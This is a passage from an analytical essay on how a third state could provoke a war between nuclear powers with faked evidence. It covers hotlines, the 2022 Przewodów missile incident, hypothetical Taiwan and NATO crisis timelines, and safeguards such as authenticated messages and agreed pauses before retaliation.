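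China has not always answered American calls. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said in 2021 that on the few occasions when Washington had used a hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room. In August 2022 Beijing suspended several military contacts after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Regular contacts resumed after the two presidents met that November. In November 2025 Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, said that he and his Chinese counterpart had agreed to set up more military channels.

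Such agreements are weak evidence that anyone would pick up the phone in a Taiwan crisis. American officials tend to see a call as a way to reduce tension, whereas Beijing has withheld contact to show displeasure. Routine use seems to help. Miller cites reports that American and Russian officers running air operations over Syria spoke on their hotline as often as ten or twelve times a day, even though their governments were on bad terms.

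In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping stated that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Their statement is sometimes mentioned as a safeguard. Shanahan, the retired US general, calls it encouraging but notes that it is not binding. It does not cover AI that sorts warning data, identifies a suspected attacker or summarises intelligence for a president. It also does not commit either side to answer a call or to stay out of the other's nuclear networks.

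In 2022 the United States, Britain and France used broader wording, saying they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" might cover the intelligence that reaches a leader. But their paper does not mention AI, and Shanahan notes that the State Department removed similar wording from its later declaration on military AI. He proposes that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning, which would at least let a president ask who had checked the output.

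### A hypothetical crisis over Taiwan

In this hypothetical crisis, Chinese warships have surrounded Taiwan for an exercise, and American carriers have moved closer. A third state wants the two sides to clash and has prepared false evidence of a Chinese attack.

In a hypothetical US–China crisis, a network that serves American bases in the western Pacific begins to fail. Technicians find malicious code that resembles earlier Chinese operations. A recording then appears online in which Chinese officers seem to order missile strikes on the same bases at dawn, ten hours away. The most urgent check is for missiles in the air, and American satellites and radars detect none. The officer on watch at the warning centre can prevent the worst outcome by reporting this over a line that does not depend on the damaged network. The deception would then work only if the officer's superiors decided that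 China was blinding them before a strike. They are most likely to think so if the network also carries orders to nuclear forces.

By hour 2, the intelligence agencies are ready to brief the White House. Analysts can check whether Chinese units are doing what the officers on the recording ordered. If the missile launchers have not moved and military radio traffic looks normal, the recording is doubtful. The key person is the official giving the briefing, who can tell the president that the code and the recording may have the same author. This check fails if a hurried summary leaves out that doubt, or if the president has already seen the recording and made up their mind.

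At hour 4, the US defence secretary calls Beijing on the defence link, and the White House tries the leader-level line. Someone with authority to speak for China could end much of the danger by answering. But a Chinese officer may not dare to talk until Xi and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, have agreed on what to say. If nobody answers, the Americans may take the silence as a sign of guilt. Meanwhile, US bombers are on alert, and Chinese satellites can see the preparations.

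At hour 7, the Chinese leadership knows that it ordered no attack, but it has to make sure that none of its own hackers acted without permission. Xi could settle the matter by having commanders question their units and authorising a reply to Washington. He would not do this if he decided that the Americans had invented the attack as an excuse to intervene. A government that knows it is innocent and has not considered a third party could easily make that mistake.

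At hour 9, the president's advisers present a plan for a limited strike on Chinese launch sites before dawn. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff can ask what the United States would lose by waiting. American bases could be hit hard if the recording is genuine, but most American forces would survive, and commanders can move aircraft and people out of danger without attacking. Japan, which hosts many of the bases, can object over its own secure line to Washington. Only the president can reject the plan, and this check fails if the president believes the United States must strike before dawn.

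At hour 10, the dawn deadline passes and nothing happens. The provoker needed a deadline to create pressure, but it also gave the Americans a set time when the story would prove false. A more careful provoker might leave out the deadline, but that would give the Americans more time to investigate.

At hour 14, Beijing calls back and denies responsibility. The denial is true, but it is weak evidence because a guilty government would say the same. Suppose American officials initially thought there was an 80% chance that China was responsible. The table uses invented figures to show how much each Chinese response should change that estimate if it were the only new evidence.

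| Chinese response | Chance if guilty | Chance if innocent | New estimate of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer for several hours | 60% | 40% | 86% |
| A denial | 95% | 100% | 79% |
| Pulling ships back from Taiwan | 20% | 60% | 57% |

A government that wants to be believed should do something it would be reluctant to do if it were guilty, such as pulling back ships or helping to investigate.

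Safeguards against escalation are weakest between hours 4 and 9, when nobody answers the phone and each side can see the other preparing. The crisis would become a war only if several people made mistakes, but one unanswered call could make all the later mistakes more likely.

If the provoker faked an American attack on China instead, the same checks would apply with the roles reversed. The danger might be greater, because China has fewer nuclear weapons and its leaders may be more afraid of losing them. A false warning of incoming missiles would be even more dangerous, whichever country received it, because its leaders would have to decide before hour 4 and would depend almost entirely on the sensors and the people reading them.

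### Poland in 2022 and the disputes of 2025

On the afternoon of November 15, 2022, during a heavy Russian bombardment of Ukraine, a missile hit the Polish village of Przewodów, near the Ukrainian border, and killed two people. The Associated Press, citing a senior US intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, a report it later withdrew. That night the Polish foreign ministry said the missile was Russian-made and summoned the Russian ambassador. Poland also raised the readiness of some military units.

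The missile was Russian-made, but that didn't show who had fired it, because both Russia and Ukraine use Soviet-designed missiles. The flight path was better evidence. Within hours, Biden said the trajectory made it unlikely that the missile had come from Russia. The next day, less than 24 hours after the missile landed, President Andrzej Duda and NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile that had gone astray. Stoltenberg said there was no sign of a deliberate attack, but he held Russia ultimately responsible because it was bombarding Ukraine.

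Volodymyr Zelensky disagreed and said he had no doubt the missile was not Ukrainian. A day later he sounded less certain and asked for Ukrainian experts to join the investigation. Ukraine would have gained from stronger NATO support, but nothing suggests that it fired at Poland on purpose or lied about the missile. Zelensky was probably repeating what his commanders had told him. The disagreement shows how an honest ally can prolong a mistaken accusation.

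In this case, it helped that governments waited for radar data before deciding what to do, and that the United States could share its findings with Poland quickly. The direct military channel to Moscow did not work. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, said his staff had tried and failed to connect him with his Russian counterpart.

In September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace in one night, and Polish and allied aircraft shot some of them down. Everyone agreed that the drones were Russian, so the dispute was about intent. Moscow said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland. Donald Trump suggested that it might have been a mistake, and Donald Tusk, Poland's prime minister, publicly rejected that. Poland asked its allies for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which any member can request when it feels threatened. Poland also received a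 useful warning during the night from Belarus, Russia's ally, that drones were heading its way.

That December, Russia accused Ukraine of sending drones to attack one of Vladimir Putin's residences and threatened to retaliate. Zelensky called the story a fabrication. Putin told Trump about the alleged attack by phone, and Trump at first said he was angry. Russia later gave an American military attaché a device that it said came from one of the drones. Within about a week, after US intelligence had examined the claim, Trump said he did not believe the attack had happened. If American intelligence was right, Putin made a false accusation directly to Trump and briefly persuaded him. This was not a catalytic plot, because Russia made the claim openly and in its own war, but a provoker with access to a leader could deceive him in the same way.

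### A hypothetical attack on a NATO member

In the second hypothetical crisis, a third state blows up a fuel depot in a NATO country on Russia's border and plants evidence that points to Russian military intelligence.

| Hour | What happens | Check and channel | Who could stop it | What would have to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The explosion kills several people, and police find parts of Russian make | Radar records and a search of the site, shared over national military lines | The duty officer at the air operations centre | Officials treat the origin of the parts as proof of who used them |
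| 2 | News agencies report a Russian attack | The government says only what it knows | The prime minister | The prime minister blames Russia and cannot easily take it back |
| 6 | The country asks for Article 4 consultations | Allies compare intelligence at NATO headquarters | Any ally that refuses to agree to a response | Every ally relies on the same planted evidence |
| 8 | An American general calls Moscow | The military line, then the presidential hotline | The chief of Russia's general staff | Nobody answers, or Moscow replies with threats |
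| 20 | The country considers hitting back alone | Its closest allies urge it to wait, over secure government lines | Its prime minister and president | Its leaders think the alliance has abandoned them |
| 36 | Russia sees allied forces gathering near its border | Russian intelligence, and the NATO–Russia line if it is still working | The Russian president | Moscow takes defensive moves for preparations to attack |

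NATO's need for agreement is the strongest check here. Under Article 5 of its treaty, an attack on one member counts as an attack on all, but each ally decides how to respond, and the alliance can act only by consensus. NATO has invoked the article only once, on September 12, 2001, the day after the terrorist attacks on the United States, and it made that decision conditional on establishing that the attacks had been directed from abroad. It confirmed the decision on October 2, after American officials had presented their evidence. NATO would probably move faster if it thought Russia had attacked, but a single doubtful ally could still demand proof.

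NATO's consensus rule does not stop a member from acting alone, and it could frustrate a frightened country's leaders so much that they do. The most useful person at hour 20 might therefore be an American president who promises to defend the country if Russia really is responsible. Its leaders could then wait without fearing that they would have to face Russia alone.

In 2022, radar data showed that Russia had not fired the missile that hit Przewodów. The invented case is harder because the bomb was planted, so there is no flight path for radar to track. Many European governments also blame Russia for real acts of sabotage in recent years, so a Russian denial would carry very little weight. Investigators would have to find a mistake in the planted evidence, which could take weeks.

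By hour 36, Moscow's reaction is as dangerous as that of the country that was attacked. If NATO sent aircraft to reassure a frightened member, Moscow might respond with a nuclear exercise, consistent with the coercive signalling that Zatsepina describes. NATO could then mistake the exercise for proof that Russia was behind the attack.

### Authenticated messages

Most proposals for stopping such a crisis are meant to make messages more trustworthy, give leaders more time or remove the most frightening targets. The easiest to adopt is a secure line that verifies who is speaking. In 2018 Trump said he had given the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, a direct phone number. Miller describes this as a private hotline without the usual protections. Now that AI can imitate voices, neither man could be sure he was talking to the other.

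A cryptographic signature or a call-back procedure can show who sent a message, but not whether it is true. Authentication would help most against a provoker that impersonated one target power to the other. It would not help if nobody answered a call, so it would be better for each side to keep a duty officer who could acknowledge a message at once, without needing permission to discuss it. Even a limited reply, such as "We have received this and are checking," would be better than silence.

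### Agreed pauses

The two powers could promise to wait for a fixed time before retaliating for an attack whose author is uncertain. Waiting makes sense for a government if:

(1 − q) × r × M > q × L

Here q is the chance that the rival is guilty, r is the chance that the pause will reveal a mistake, M is the harm from retaliating against an innocent rival, and L is the extra harm from waiting if the rival is guilty. Suppose q is 80%, r is 50%, M is 100 and L is 10. Waiting avoids an expected harm of (1 − q)rM = 10 and adds an expected harm of qL = 8, so the government should wait, even though it thinks its rival is probably guilty.

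If the state could lose much of its nuclear force by waiting, L might be 30. The right side then rises to 24, and pausing looks unwise. If the pause is too short to learn much, r might fall to 20%. The left side then falls to 4, and waiting is not worthwhile even if L is only 10.

An agreement to pause before retaliating should probably cover only incidents such as sabotage, cyberattacks and suspicious recordings, where waiting an extra day usually does little harm. Governments are unlikely to promise to wait while missiles approach. An attacker could also strike and then use the pause to prepare a second attack. The agreement would therefore have to allow defensive steps, such as dispersing aircraft, but these can alarm the other side. Well-hidden forces, such as submarines and mobile command posts, also let a government wait, and may do as much as any agreement to prevent hasty retaliation.

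### Joint inquiries

Russia and NATO, or China and the United States, could investigate an ambiguous attack together. A full inquiry seems unrealistic because neither side would open its secret networks to the other, and a guilty government could take part to learn what investigators knew. Evidence from an interested party, such as the device Russia gave the Americans after the alleged attack on Putin's residence, may also persuade nobody unless the other side can check where it came from.

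A limited exchange of evidence might help stop a crisis. Each government could agree to send the other side one or two clues that the recipient can check independently, such as a server address or a serial number, and to reply by a set time. Washington and Moscow could use their risk reduction centres for these exchanges, and Washington and Beijing could create something similar. The exchange might also expose a third state that had struck both powers.

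### Pledges to leave nuclear command systems alone

A pledge between great powers not to hack each other's nuclear command and warning systems would be hard to verify. Militaries would also be reluctant to make it, because some of those systems support conventional forces too. And the pledge would not bind a third state trying to provoke a conflict between them.

A pledge not to intrude on warning networks could still change whom a victim blames for an intrusion. Suppose that nine out of ten intrusions come from the victim's main rival and one comes from someone else. If the pledge cut the rival's intrusions by two-thirds, there would be three from the rival for every one from someone else. The rival's share would fall from 90% to 75%, giving the victim more reason to consider a third party. But if the victim still blamed the rival, it would be more alarmed than before, because the rival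 would seem to have broken a promise. A pledge would therefore be safer with a duty to report suspected intrusions, like the one in Article 3 of the 1971 US–Soviet agreement.

### Reviving the Soviet idea

The two powers could also revive the part of Semenov's proposal that Washington never accepted, a promise to consult whenever a third state might be trying to set them against each other. They would only have to ask each other, before using force, whether someone else might be responsible, even if they could not agree on who.

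In 1970 Kissinger worried that a joint policy against provokers would look like a pact against China. A US–China policy could now alarm Taiwan, and a US–Russia one could alarm Ukraine, because each might fear that the great powers would dismiss evidence of a real attack as a trick. A client that feels abandoned has more reason to provoke a crisis, so Washington would have to make clear that consulting a rival would not delay help to an ally already under attack.
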